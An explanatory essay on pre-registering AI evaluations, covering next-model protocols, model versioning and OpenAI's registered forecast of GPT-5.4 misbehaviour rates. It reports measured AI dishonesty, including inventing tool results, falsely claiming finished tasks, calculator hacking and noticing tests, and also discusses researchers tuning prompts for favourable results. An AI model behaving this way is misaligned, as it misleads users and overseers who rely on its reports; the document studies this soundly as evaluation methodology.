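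A weakness of Phase 5 is that the evaluators explore the full data before running the planned analyses, and may revise the plan if they see something unexpected, as long as they document the change. An analysis chosen after seeing the results is exploratory, however well they document it. A stricter team would run the original analysis anyway and report the revised one next to it.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the procedure with five unregistered published studies and one hypothetical case. In one of the published studies, Binkyte (2025) asked whether AI agents respond to fair treatment by other agents. For phase 1, Carro and colleagues list the study's goals, including finding out whether fair treatment influences a negotiation. Binkyte had planned to train models to predict the agents' decisions, but had set no minimum accuracy for the models and no threshold for statistical significance.

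In Phase 2, the experiment itself, Agent A proposes how to divide ten tokens (units of a shared resource). Agent B accepts or rejects the offer, rates A's respectfulness and clarity on a five-point scale, and explains its decision. Binkyte varied whether A was polite or dismissive, whether it gave a clear or a vague reason, whether the agents were cooperating or competing, and whether the split was 5–5, 6–4 or 7–3. Binkyte ran each of the 24 resulting scenarios five times, for 120 runs in total.

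For phase 3, Carro and colleagues note that the study was not registered and that they had to guess its timetable. In phase 4, GPT-4 wrote A's proposals at a temperature of 0.7, and Binkyte used 0.6 for B to make its judgements steadier. In phase 5, Binkyte trained two simple kinds of model to predict acceptance from the split and B's two ratings. In phase 6, Binkyte concluded that tone and justification affected acceptance even when the split stayed the same, and that respect mattered more when agents cooperated, while clear explanation mattered more when they competed. Carro and colleagues judge that the study met its goals.

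With criteria that loose, it could hardly have failed. The contrast between cooperation and competition rests on 60 runs in each setting, covering only 12 different scenarios. A useful registration would have included acceptance as the main outcome, a prediction of which rating would matter more in which setting, and a minimum size for the difference.

Another case shows why a completed form is of little use without a date. Researchers searched for prompts that would make GPT-3 produce false statements. Carro and colleagues list the target as more than 70 percent false statements, and the result was 74 percent. But Carro and colleagues filled in the form after the study was published, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers set that target before they saw the result. None of the six cases tests whether PREP-Eval improves an evaluation.

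The procedure also takes time. Carro and colleagues advise against it for purely exploratory work, routine tests with settled methods, and projects with very short deadlines. That might exclude some safety tests in which the testers get only a few days with a model before its release. However, Carro and colleagues also report that the UK's AI Security Institute uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations. A team that writes its plan while waiting for access may lose little time.

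### How six students used a registration form

In 2023, Hofman and colleagues suggested a forerunner of both proposals, in which researchers working on predictive models register twice, once before training and once before testing.

In one example, a researcher who predicts whether a social media post will be shared at least ten times can be right nearly 100 percent of the time, because few posts are shared that often. If she predicts the number of shares instead, her model explains only about 35 percent of the variation. She could honestly report either figure. Before training, she therefore fills in a form committing to an outcome, a measure of success and the simpler models she will use for comparison. On a second form, before testing, she describes the finished model, states whether she has already looked at the test data, and lists any changes.

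Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the forms in separate 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a school survey with 12 possible outcome measures and 24 predictors. Before the session, they received data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could examine each variable but couldn't see which predictors were related to depression.

The forms influenced some decisions. One student had registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the average value, and kept to it despite later preferring the most common value. But several students treated the form as a list of options, and the researchers had to remind them to commit to one. Five of the six saw benefits in registration.

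The students were less reliable when asked what they would do if the final test went badly. Half described steps that reused the test data, such as adjusting the model and retesting it. Unless they disclosed this, their final score would overstate the model's performance. Two thought they should be able to keep updating the registration. With six volunteers and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the forms improve research. But it suggests that some researchers will fill in a form without understanding why it has to stay fixed. Hofman and colleagues conclude that these researchers may need more training than a short session allows.

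### Objections from cheapness, open code and surprise

Vaccaro argues that such cheap experiments are worth registering, contrary to John Horton and his colleagues, and cites a precedent from meta-analysis, in which researchers pool the results of published studies. Redoing a meta-analysis costs almost nothing, yet registration in databases such as PROSPERO is now widely endorsed because researchers have so much freedom in choosing which studies to include. The precedent is good, but registration slows a search for a favorable result only if researchers register before they start searching, so Vaccaro's argument assumes that most of them are honest.

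Because experiments on AI models are cheap to run, one might also object that researchers need only release their code, since anyone can then rerun the experiment. Vaccaro answers that released code reproduces only the version the researcher chose to publish, not the ones she abandoned. Outsiders could look for those themselves, but reviewers are short of time and the cost of many runs adds up. This is consistent with Vaccaro's claim that searching is cheap, because a researcher spreads her search over months of ordinary work, while a reviewer would have to do it within a few weeks for somebody else's paper.

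One advantage of open code over registration is that it works even if the researcher lied. A sceptic who suspects that a result depends on the prompt's wording can test ten other wordings for ten dollars. But this isn't possible if the company has withdrawn the model, if the prompts are confidential, or if each run takes days and needs human graders. Many safety tests meet at least one of these conditions. Vaccaro recommends that researchers using companies' models also archive everything they sent and received, because a model's behaviour can change even when its version number doesn't.

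Some critics fear that registration would discourage the unplanned exploration behind many important findings. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results exploratory, and can then test them in a registered follow-up. The work on emergent misalignment roughly followed this pattern. The team found the effect by accident and then measured it on pre-registered questions. A student in the study by Hofman and colleagues worried that the forms would have prevented an earlier discovery, then realised that the work had been exploratory and wouldn't have needed them.

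This reply requires little trust, because a reader can check whether a supposed prediction appears in the dated plan. Journals may still come to treat exploratory papers as second-rate. To avoid shutting these papers out, Vaccaro proposes that journals accept unregistered work if its authors disclose how they searched and test their result under many other settings.

### Registering a whole set of versions

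Critics also object that any single version of an AI experiment is arbitrary. If a researcher registers one wording, one temperature and one grader, her result is honest but may not hold for any other combination. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests that researchers register a set of versions, run them all, and combine the results by a rule fixed in advance. They might plot every result in order of size (a specification curve), pool the results in a statistical model, or report the worst one.

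The rule for summarising results across versions of an experiment can decide whether the new model passes. Suppose the researcher registers three wordings, two temperatures and two graders, which makes 12 versions. The new model deceives less often in ten of them and more often in two. Deception falls by 22 percent in the median version and rises by 15 percent in the worst. The new model therefore meets her threshold of a 20 percent fall under a median rule but fails under a worst-case rule. Without a registered rule, an optimist could reasonably quote the median and a pessimist the worst case.

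A worst-case rule suits safety tests because users will find the wordings that go wrong, but it must allow for chance. If both models deceived 6 percent of the time and each gave 1,000 answers, the difference in their numbers of deceptive answers would have a standard deviation of about 11. In the worst of 12 independent comparisons, the new model would typically have about 17 more deceptive answers than the old one by chance alone. The researcher should therefore collect more answers for each wording, or register that she will rerun the worst one and count only the new result.

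She also still has to choose the set, and if she fills it with wordings that rarely provoke deception, the new model will do well in all 12 versions. Readers can check for this and object that the wordings are too easy, because the registration lists them. But they have to trust that she hasn't already tried a larger set and kept the 12 she liked.

A set of versions also suits researchers who don't want to use significance tests. Vaccaro answers critics who associate registration with p-values by pointing out that researchers can equally well register an estimate and its margin of error, or a measure of predictive accuracy. For the deception test, a reader would learn more from the range of results over 12 versions than from a p-value for one of them.

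### Researchers who pilot in secret

The hardest objection to answer is that a researcher can try many wordings in secret and then lie about her pilot work. Vaccaro admits this and says only that sharing raw outputs and code would make the lie easier to detect. Disclosure probably helps honest researchers most, since they might otherwise forget how many wordings they tried or persuade themselves that the early ones didn't count.

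Carro and colleagues suggest a safeguard that depends less on researchers' honesty. If outsiders review the plan and ask for changes, a researcher who has secretly finished her study will have to run it again in a form she hasn't tested. They say that even minor changes can be enough. But she could rerun a study like this in an afternoon, and a minor change might not change her result. Reviewers would do better to ask for something that could, such as 300 new prompts written by somebody else. Another option is to wait for a model that nobody outside the company developing it has used.

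## Registering a study on a model that has not been released

A drug trial's registration date is evidence that the researchers planned their analysis before seeing the results, because the patients have not yet taken the drug. The date is much weaker evidence when the study tests a language model that has already been released, since the researcher could have run every version of her test before registering one.

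### The next-model protocol

Under the protocol that Thomas and colleagues published in June 2026, a researcher finishes her procedure on current models, registers it, and runs it once on the first eligible model released afterwards.

A researcher can't adjust her prompts to a model she can't use. Thomas and colleagues also expect that a prompt tuned to get a particular answer from one model will often fail on another. They had to test this because it is a claim about how models behave.

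An eligibility rule such as "the next good model" would let the researcher reject a release because she disliked its answers, but "the next model of any kind" might commit her to a tiny model that can't follow her instructions. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families in advance and adding thresholds that anyone can check, such as a price range, a minimum benchmark score or a maximum share of unusable answers. She should also write down what happens if a company starts a new family or retires an old one.

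A rule that excludes models with too many unusable answers can exclude the wrong ones. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers withdrew their earlier finding that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Of the 11 current models they tested, eight failed under a tight limit on answer length but gave valid output under a generous one. Models that reason at length can reach the limit before they answer. Thomas and colleagues mostly allowed 512 tokens per answer, and one of their models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gave no usable results. The token limit may not have been the cause, but a safety researcher should check her length limits on current reasoning models before registering, since she would least want to exclude these by accident.

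### A test with no effect to find

Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks for which they knew the right answer to measure how often a hack carries over. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews came from a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so presumably none came from an AI. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets between the two days, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time. A dishonest researcher would want to find many AI reviews, or to show that her diet programme made people eat less on the second day.

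Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some prompts were neutral and others favoured the wanted answer, for instance by suggesting that polished wording might be a sign of AI. The mitigation rate is the share of hacks that failed on the next model with usable answers, counting only hacks for which such a model existed.

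| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Result that counts as a hack | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Hacks found | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 | 32 |
| Mitigation rate (95% interval) | 73.9% (53.5 to 87.5) | 72.7% (58.2 to 83.7) |

A strategic researcher might register the configuration that scored highest on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. The mitigation rate was still at least 60 percent under either strategy. It was at least 50 percent when Thomas and colleagues analyzed each company's models separately, though those comparisons involved few hacks.

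Thomas and colleagues registered their own study on 25 March 2026, when 14 of the 20 models were already out. Under their rule, the first eligible model after that date was xAI's Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had produced hacks on GPT 5.4, the model before it, one with the reviews and six with the diaries. Six of the seven failed on Grok 4.20. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from about 49 to 97 percent. They disclose that GPT 5.4 was missing from the registered list of pilot models, but this makes little difference, because all five hacks also fail on Grok 4.20 if GPT 5.3 Chat is the starting point instead.

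A protocol that made every finding disappear would have a perfect mitigation rate, so Thomas and colleagues also tested whether theirs preserves true effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55 to 95 percent of pairs. At every strength of effect, an effect that appeared with one model reappeared with the next model about as often as it did in a second measurement with the same model.

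Someone who registered on a random day during the study would have waited 14.5 days on average for an eligible model. A researcher who wants the successor to one company's chatbot would wait longer; counting only the OpenAI models in the study, the average would have been about 38 days. Waiting for a better model without registering wouldn't have ruled out a hack, because four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that produced one.

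### How many of the hacks were accidents

The mitigation rate for the diaries is less impressive than it looks. The calculations below use the paper's published results but are not from the paper.

Suppose a model ignored the diaries and flipped a fair coin for each of the 100 pairs. It would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31 percent of runs, and each of those runs would count as a hack. The next coin-flipping model would then fail to repeat the hack 69 percent of the time, even though no prompt had influenced either model's choices. Thomas and colleagues observed a failure rate of 72.7 percent.

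Every configuration used the same 100 pairs, and a model that judged them all correctly would pick the second day 49 times on every run. Models agree about easy pairs, so their totals should vary less than independent coin flips would. As expected, 44 of the 184 usable results (about 24 percent) reached 53 percent, fewer than coin flips would produce. But using this lower figure hardly improves the comparison. A configuration chosen at random would fail on a given model 76 percent of the time, and one that had just hacked the previous model failed 73 percent of the time. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next, which is what we'd expect if most of the hacks were accidents.

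Thomas and colleagues tried other thresholds and found that the mitigation rate stayed high unless the threshold was very low. Chance alone would produce the same pattern, since a higher threshold is harder to reach twice. At a threshold of 55 percent, 16 of the 19 hacks in their table (84 percent) failed on the next model, and coin flips would give 82 percent. They note that a threshold of 59 percent corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance test. Only two of the 184 results reached it.

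The researchers chose the lower threshold to detect a shift of three percentage points, but a larger sample would have been a better choice. With about 750 pairs, a model guessing at random would score 53 percent or higher only about 5 percent of the time, and the full dataset contained 9,161 pairs.

A real hack should work on several models. The best candidate in the diary task is the prompt with a few worked examples. It met the threshold on 8 of 17 models and carried over to the next model in 5 of those 8 cases. This observation is exploratory, and one of the 11 configurations had to come out highest. Still, it suggests that the hacks most likely to be real may also be the most likely to carry over to a new model.

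The peer reviews provide better evidence for the protocol. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of them as AI when it saw them one at a time and between 11 and 13 when it saw them in batches of ten, a difference too large to be an accident. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, labelled none as AI in the one batched configuration where it gave usable answers. But the three Anthropic models released between November 2025 and February 2026 all produced hacks with batched reviews, so a researcher who had registered only Anthropic models could have kept her hack for several months.

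There is still good reason to wait for an unreleased model, because a registered run on one protects readers against both lucky and tuned results. But running the old model on fresh diaries would also have exposed most of the lucky results, so the experiment doesn't yet show how much changing the model adds.

### When the model is the thing under study

Thomas and colleagues treated models as instruments that should give the same reading whichever company made them. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), a paper on software-engineering research, points out that the choice of model may matter little when the model only produces labels that researchers check against a reliable reference. In a safety test, however, the researcher wants to measure the differences between models.

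Suppose she notices that the old chatbot invents searches 90 times per 1,000 answers for users who say they are in a hurry, and 60 times for everyone else. She registers this comparison for the successor, which invents 60 per 1,000 in both groups. She may have found the original pattern by trying many kinds of user until one stood out, or the pattern may have been real and the company fixed it. The missing effect could be good news about the model, whereas in the diet example it would count against the researcher.

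She can separate these explanations by registering a second run of the old model on fresh prompts that the new model will also answer. Somebody else should write these prompts before the release, using the same method as for the original prompts.

| Old model, fresh prompts | New model, fresh prompts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect appears | Effect appears | The effect is real and carries over |
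| Effect appears | No effect | The effect was real and the new model behaves differently |
| No effect | No effect | The first finding was luck or p-hacking |
| No effect | Effect appears | The first finding was weak, and the new one needs its own replication |

She should also register a test comparing the two models' effects, because a significant result on one model and a non-significant result on the other don't show that the models differ. For example, each model might give 1,000 answers to hurried users and 1,000 to other users. If the old model gave 90 deceptive answers to hurried users and the new one gave 78, and both gave 60 to other users, only the old model's effect would be significant. But the difference between 30 extra deceptive answers and 18 could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.46).

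*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) uses a similar two-stage design to test whether an earlier study's findings about detecting flaws in blockchain programs hold beyond GPT-4. The researchers planned to repeat the study with the same prompt, data and method before moving to other model families. If they had changed everything at once, they couldn't have said why a result failed to replicate.

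The old model may no longer be available to rerun. OpenAI had scheduled the three versions of GPT-4 in that earlier study for shutdown in 2026. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that four of the eight model variants in its main results became unavailable within about a month of the measurements. The chatbot researcher should therefore run the old model on the fresh prompts as soon as she has registered, and again on the day of the release if she still can. If the two runs differ by more than chance would explain, the old model has probably changed.

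Registering several successive models gives more information than registering one. If the effect still appears in the old model but not in the next three, the company has probably changed something lasting. If it comes and goes, it may depend on a model's size or price tier. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) cautions that models released at different times also differ in size, tier and training method, so a trend across releases doesn't show what caused it. The paper also recommends using new test items alongside the frozen ones, since published items can end up in training data.

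A researcher who tests several models must decide beforehand how to combine the results. If she tests three models at the 5 percent level and the effect doesn't exist, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 percent, assuming the errors are independent. If she requires the effect to appear in at least two of the three, the chance of wrongly concluding that it exists falls below 1 percent under the same assumption.

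*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) is an early example of registering predictions for many future models. In May 2024, its researchers published formulas that predicted how models would do on difficult tasks from their scores on standard benchmarks. They promised to check the formulas after four months, and did so on 20 newly released models, including Llama 3.1-405B, one of the most capable open models at the time. The predictions held up well, which supports the optimists' view that people can learn about stronger models from weaker ones, at least for capabilities. However, the formulas could not predict a new model's performance without its benchmark scores, and they were tested on tasks such as word puzzles and arithmetic, which are very different from honesty under pressure.

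### Which date counts as the release

The registered run by Thomas and colleagues shows how hard it is to define a release. They wrote that the later models did not exist when they registered on 25 March, but xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) list Grok 4.20 as live on 10 March. Thomas and colleagues used 31 March, the release date given in OpenRouter's *Grok 4.20*. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models, and the registration required models to appear there. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives 14 April for the version that Google hosts. Design for Online's *xAI*, a third-party catalogue page and a weaker source, dates OpenRouter's entry for a beta version to 12 March.

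Readers have to trust Thomas and colleagues' statement that they evaluated no later model before registering. There is no reason to doubt it, but the protocol was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The result doesn't depend on Grok 4.20, because all seven of GPT 5.4's hacks also failed on Claude Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April.

Models whose files anyone can download have even more possible release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four for each model: the announcement, the first hosted access, the publication of the files, and when a particular group can run them. The Chinese company Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 on the day it announced the model, and published the files 11 days later. For a registration, the safest rule is to count a model as released once anyone outside the company can use it anywhere, including in a beta. If the researcher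 learns that someone could use the model before the registration, they should move to the next model.

### Models that insiders already use

A company's staff can have access to a model months before the public does. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* says that OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from text, about seven months before releasing it. Outside partners can have early access too. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that launch partners had Claude Mythos Preview well before its launch on 7 April 2026, and quotes Anthropic as saying that it deployed the model internally first. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that for many models nobody has disclosed how long outside evaluators had access. A registration for a study on an unreleased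 model should therefore state whether any of the registration's authors, or anyone who advised them, has used the model.

An insider can make a more convincing forecast by registering it before training begins, because nobody can have examined the model yet. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes how the Marin team did this for a model with 129 billion parameters. The team registered a loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, of 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. But loss is among the easiest things to predict about a model, and nobody has shown that they can predict deception as precisely.

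A more serious problem for safety research is that some models may never become eligible. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) observes that a company can use a model internally for its whole lifetime without offering it to the public. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while only 20 percent expected public release. If companies also hold back the models that do badly on safety tests, the released models will look better than the full set, and a long series of registered tests could make models in general seem safer than they are.

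METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that tests just before release come too late to prevent theft of the model or misuse by staff, and that companies should test earlier and forecast dangerous capabilities before training. A registration could likewise use internal deployment as its trigger, for example "the first model that the company uses to do its own AI research". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a similar definition, based on the work a model does inside the company, whether or not the public can also use it. But outsiders could apply such a rule only if the company told them when it had begun using the model and let somebody test it.

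### One name for several models

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) examined how often models change under an unchanged name. It tracked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, requesting a single token each time and recording the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, which can shift even if the visible text stays the same. It found 37 suspected changes in 29 services. All but three involved models with downloadable files, which users might expect to be stable. When asked about the changes, Nebius AI, one of the providers, said it makes changes regularly.

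A dated version name helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that a provider may change the setup behind a name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and still regard it as the same model, whereas most detection methods are designed to detect one model being swapped for another. The benchmark results on OpenRouter's page for Grok 4.20 come from at least two versions, "0309" and "0309 v2". Without reasoning, the first scored 69.6 percent on a telecoms customer-service test and the second 59.9 percent. If the chatbot researcher tested one version and her critic tested the other, both could report their results for "Grok 4.20" accurately and still disagree. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on security research, asks researchers to give the exact version or the date on which they used the model.

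Routing can affect results even within a single test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that requests to Claude Fable 5 which trigger its safeguards could go to Opus 4.8 instead. A researcher who sends 1,000 prompts, some of them about weapons, might receive answers from both models and attribute all of them to Fable 5. The prompts most likely to be rerouted are the ones that matter most in a safety test. She should register how she will identify the model behind each answer and report rerouted prompts separately, because customers will use the combined system, while a forecast about Fable 5 concerns only one part of it.

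## OpenAI's registered forecast of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour

In March 2026 a team at OpenAI registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.4 that reasons before it answers, would mislead people in everyday use. The team later checked the forecasts against about 700,000 real conversations. An outsider can register a prediction about 1,000 prompts of her own, but only the developer can measure these everyday rates. The team also published its revisions and mistakes, so readers can see how the verdict changed.

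### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation, because it imitates a model's release by replaying old conversations with the new model.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2, the previous model in the series, to compare two train routes, and then asked about ticket prices. Software removes identifying details and everything after the question about prices, including GPT-5.2's reply. GPT-5.4 then answers that question, with tools and settings as close as possible to those in ChatGPT. The team repeats this with a large random sample of conversations.

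An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before. For each kind already on the list, a grader with fixed instructions marks the replies that show it, and the share of replies it marks is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks GPT-5.4's replies to real users, and the team compares the two shares.

The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it misses behaviour that develops as a user and a model respond to each other. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

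The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, praise for extremists and replies that encourage a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results, claiming to have finished a task, or stating something as fact when the model's reasoning indicates it isn't true. One was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The last was evaluation awareness, which the grader marked when the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested.

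The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, which could read the new model's private reasoning when it judged dishonesty. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and work done with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Three hypotheses and a scoring rule

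The team registered three hypotheses on the Open Science Framework. The primary one, H1, was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the assumption that they would equal GPT-5.2's. H2 was that the simulation would also beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test of real prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. H3 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003 percent of GPT-5.4's replies.

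H2 was easier to meet than it may seem. A model fails far more often on deliberately difficult prompts than in ordinary use, so the team had to estimate the ordinary rate from the test rate. For each category, it fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, relating the test rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to their ordinary rates, then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's ordinary rate. Three points are a weak basis for a forecast. Challenging Prompts also covered only nine of the 20 categories, none of them about dishonesty.

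To score the forecasts, Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which extends the logarithmic score to counts. If a forecaster states a rate p, and K out of N replies turn out to be bad, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

and lower is better. Each bad reply adds −ln p, which is large if the forecaster thought bad replies very unlikely. Each good reply adds −ln(1 − p), which is tiny when p is small. Like the logarithmic score, the rule is proper.

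The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking. It predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but GPT-5.4's rate rose to 35.2. The table gives the scores for 100,000 replies.

| Forecast | Rate per 100,000 | Added by bad replies | Added by good replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1.7 | 386.6 | 1.7 | 388.3 |
| Same rate as GPT-5.2 | 11.0 | 320.8 | 11.0 | 331.8 |
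| Perfect forecast | 35.2 | 279.9 | 35.2 | 315.1 |

Both real forecasts were too low, but the naive one scored 17 points worse than a perfect forecast, while the simulation scored 73 points worse. The team divides these scores by the number of replies, so the 56-point gap becomes about 0.0006 per reply.

For H1, the team averaged these gaps over all 20 categories, so common kinds of misbehaviour dominate the result. For praise of extremists, the simulation's forecast was 1.3 cases per 100,000, the naive forecast (GPT-5.2's rate) was 0.9, and the actual rate was 4.6. The naive forecast was about five times too low, yet the simulation scored only 1.4 points better. For lying about tools, which is much more common, it scored 97 points better. Williams and colleagues write that they care more about how many times too high or too low a forecast is than about the absolute difference, but that such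 ratios are hard to test statistically. They therefore used the likelihood score for the registered tests and ratios for most of their charts.

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods were equally good, the gap in each category would be equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore tries every combination of signs for the gaps (512 for the nine categories in H2). The p-value is the share of combinations that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real results do.

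### How the verdict changed between March and the final paper

Williams and colleagues probably submitted their first registration a few hours to a day after GPT-5.4's release, although they describe it as before the release. They submitted it on 6 March 2026, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and Fortune (2026) reported that the model was reaching ChatGPT subscribers that day. The study's measurement period was to begin seven days after release and began on 12 March, which also implies a 5 March release. The delay doesn't affect the test, because the conversations that would decide it had not yet taken place.

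After the release, the team made its simulation more realistic, which changed the forecasts. It registered the new forecasts on 20 April without changing the categories, hypotheses, scoring rule or measurement period. The conversations that would be used to score them had existed for weeks by then, but Williams and colleagues state that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The April forecasts were therefore outcome-blinded, but unlike with the March forecasts, readers have to take the team's word for it.

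After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in the comparison forecasts. It had miscalculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts, which made them look worse than they were. It had also recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when the correct figure was 267.7. The paper's appendix gives the results for all three stages.

| Stage | H1: categories won | H1: p-value | H2: categories won | H2: p-value |
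|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered on 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts registered on 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections made with outcomes known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The March forecasts are the strictest test, and they supported neither hypothesis. H1 also failed at every later stage. The April forecasts appeared to support H2 strongly, but the baseline they were compared with had been miscalculated. After the correction, the final p-value for H2 was 0.047, or 24 combinations out of 512, and two more would have put it above the 5 percent threshold. Williams and colleagues say that the final H2 result is not confirmatory.

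The copying error in the spreadsheet put the previous rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies, when it was actually 268. The simulation had forecast a rate of 127 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 322. That forecast looked good compared with a previous rate of 74, but poor compared with 268. A recalculation from the published rates, which is not in the paper, suggests that correcting this one number explains nearly all of the change in H1 between April and the final version.

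Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect that the team chose them to improve its result. If the team had published only the final analysis and called it pre-registered, few readers could have noticed. The paper's abstract discloses less than its appendix. It reports that the simulation beats forecasts from adversarially chosen prompts, which was the secondary hypothesis, but not that the primary hypothesis failed. This isn't outcome switching, because the body of the paper reports both results.

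### Where the simulation helped

The simulation was most successful at forecasting lies about tools, the category closest to the question in the chatbot example. GPT-5.2 had misstated or invented tool results 65 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207, about three times the old rate. The simulation also correctly forecast a large fall in needless requests for confirmation, from 45 to 23; the real figure was 18.

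The simulation did badly when little had changed. It came closer than the naive forecast in three of the nine categories where the real rate moved by a factor of less than 1.5, and in eight of the 11 where the rate moved more. Williams and colleagues partly attribute the failure of H1 to the similarity between the two models, since an assumption of no change is hard to beat when not much changes. That explanation is fair, but the comparison favours the simulation in the categories with large changes, because the naive forecast is by definition wrong there by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer also can't know before the release which categories those will be.

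Two other figures in the paper and its publicity are less impressive when compared with the naive forecast, which repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), also reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the naive forecast, and a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both. (These calculations are not from the paper.) Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecaster who knows which ones are common will get a high correlation.

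Williams and colleagues traced the worst errors by simulating GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time with its own conversations. A perfectly realistic simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from chance. This one didn't, and its lack of realism explained most of the largest misses, including the one for calculator hacking. With a realistic simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used for the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed.

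The timing of the old conversations also mattered. GPT-5.2's came from 11 December to 31 January, and GPT-5.4's from two weeks in March. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI adjusts a model's standing instructions while it is in use, which may explain some of this variation. Part of any apparent change between models could therefore be ordinary week-to-week drift. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

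### The 92 percent figure

In the study's best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a category's rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92 percent) where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts did so in seven. None of the three registered hypotheses concerned the direction of change, and most of the cases, which are listed in the paper's appendix, aren't from GPT-5.4.

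| New model | Type of forecast | Large changes | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Retrospective | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Retrospective | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Outcome-blinded | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Only the four cases from GPT-5.4 are forecasts in the ordinary sense. All four were correct, which would happen one time in 16 with coin tosses. For the other nine, the team ran the simulation after the real rates were available. This matters even if nobody cheated, because a team that develops a method on past releases will naturally keep the version that works on them.

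Small changes are harder to predict, and including them narrows the gap between the two methods. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4's nine categories, each method was right in seven. Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism, where all four models scored perfectly on the old test, so it couldn't predict a change in either direction. Williams and colleagues counted these ties as errors. That is reasonable, since the test failed to predict the changes, but these errors reflect the test's saturation more than the merits of simulation.

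A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know how often the simulation gets the direction right when it predicts a large change. The paper doesn't report this, but its rounded figures allow an estimate. The simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 in about 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved the same way in ten of them. That 83 percent accuracy would still be useful.

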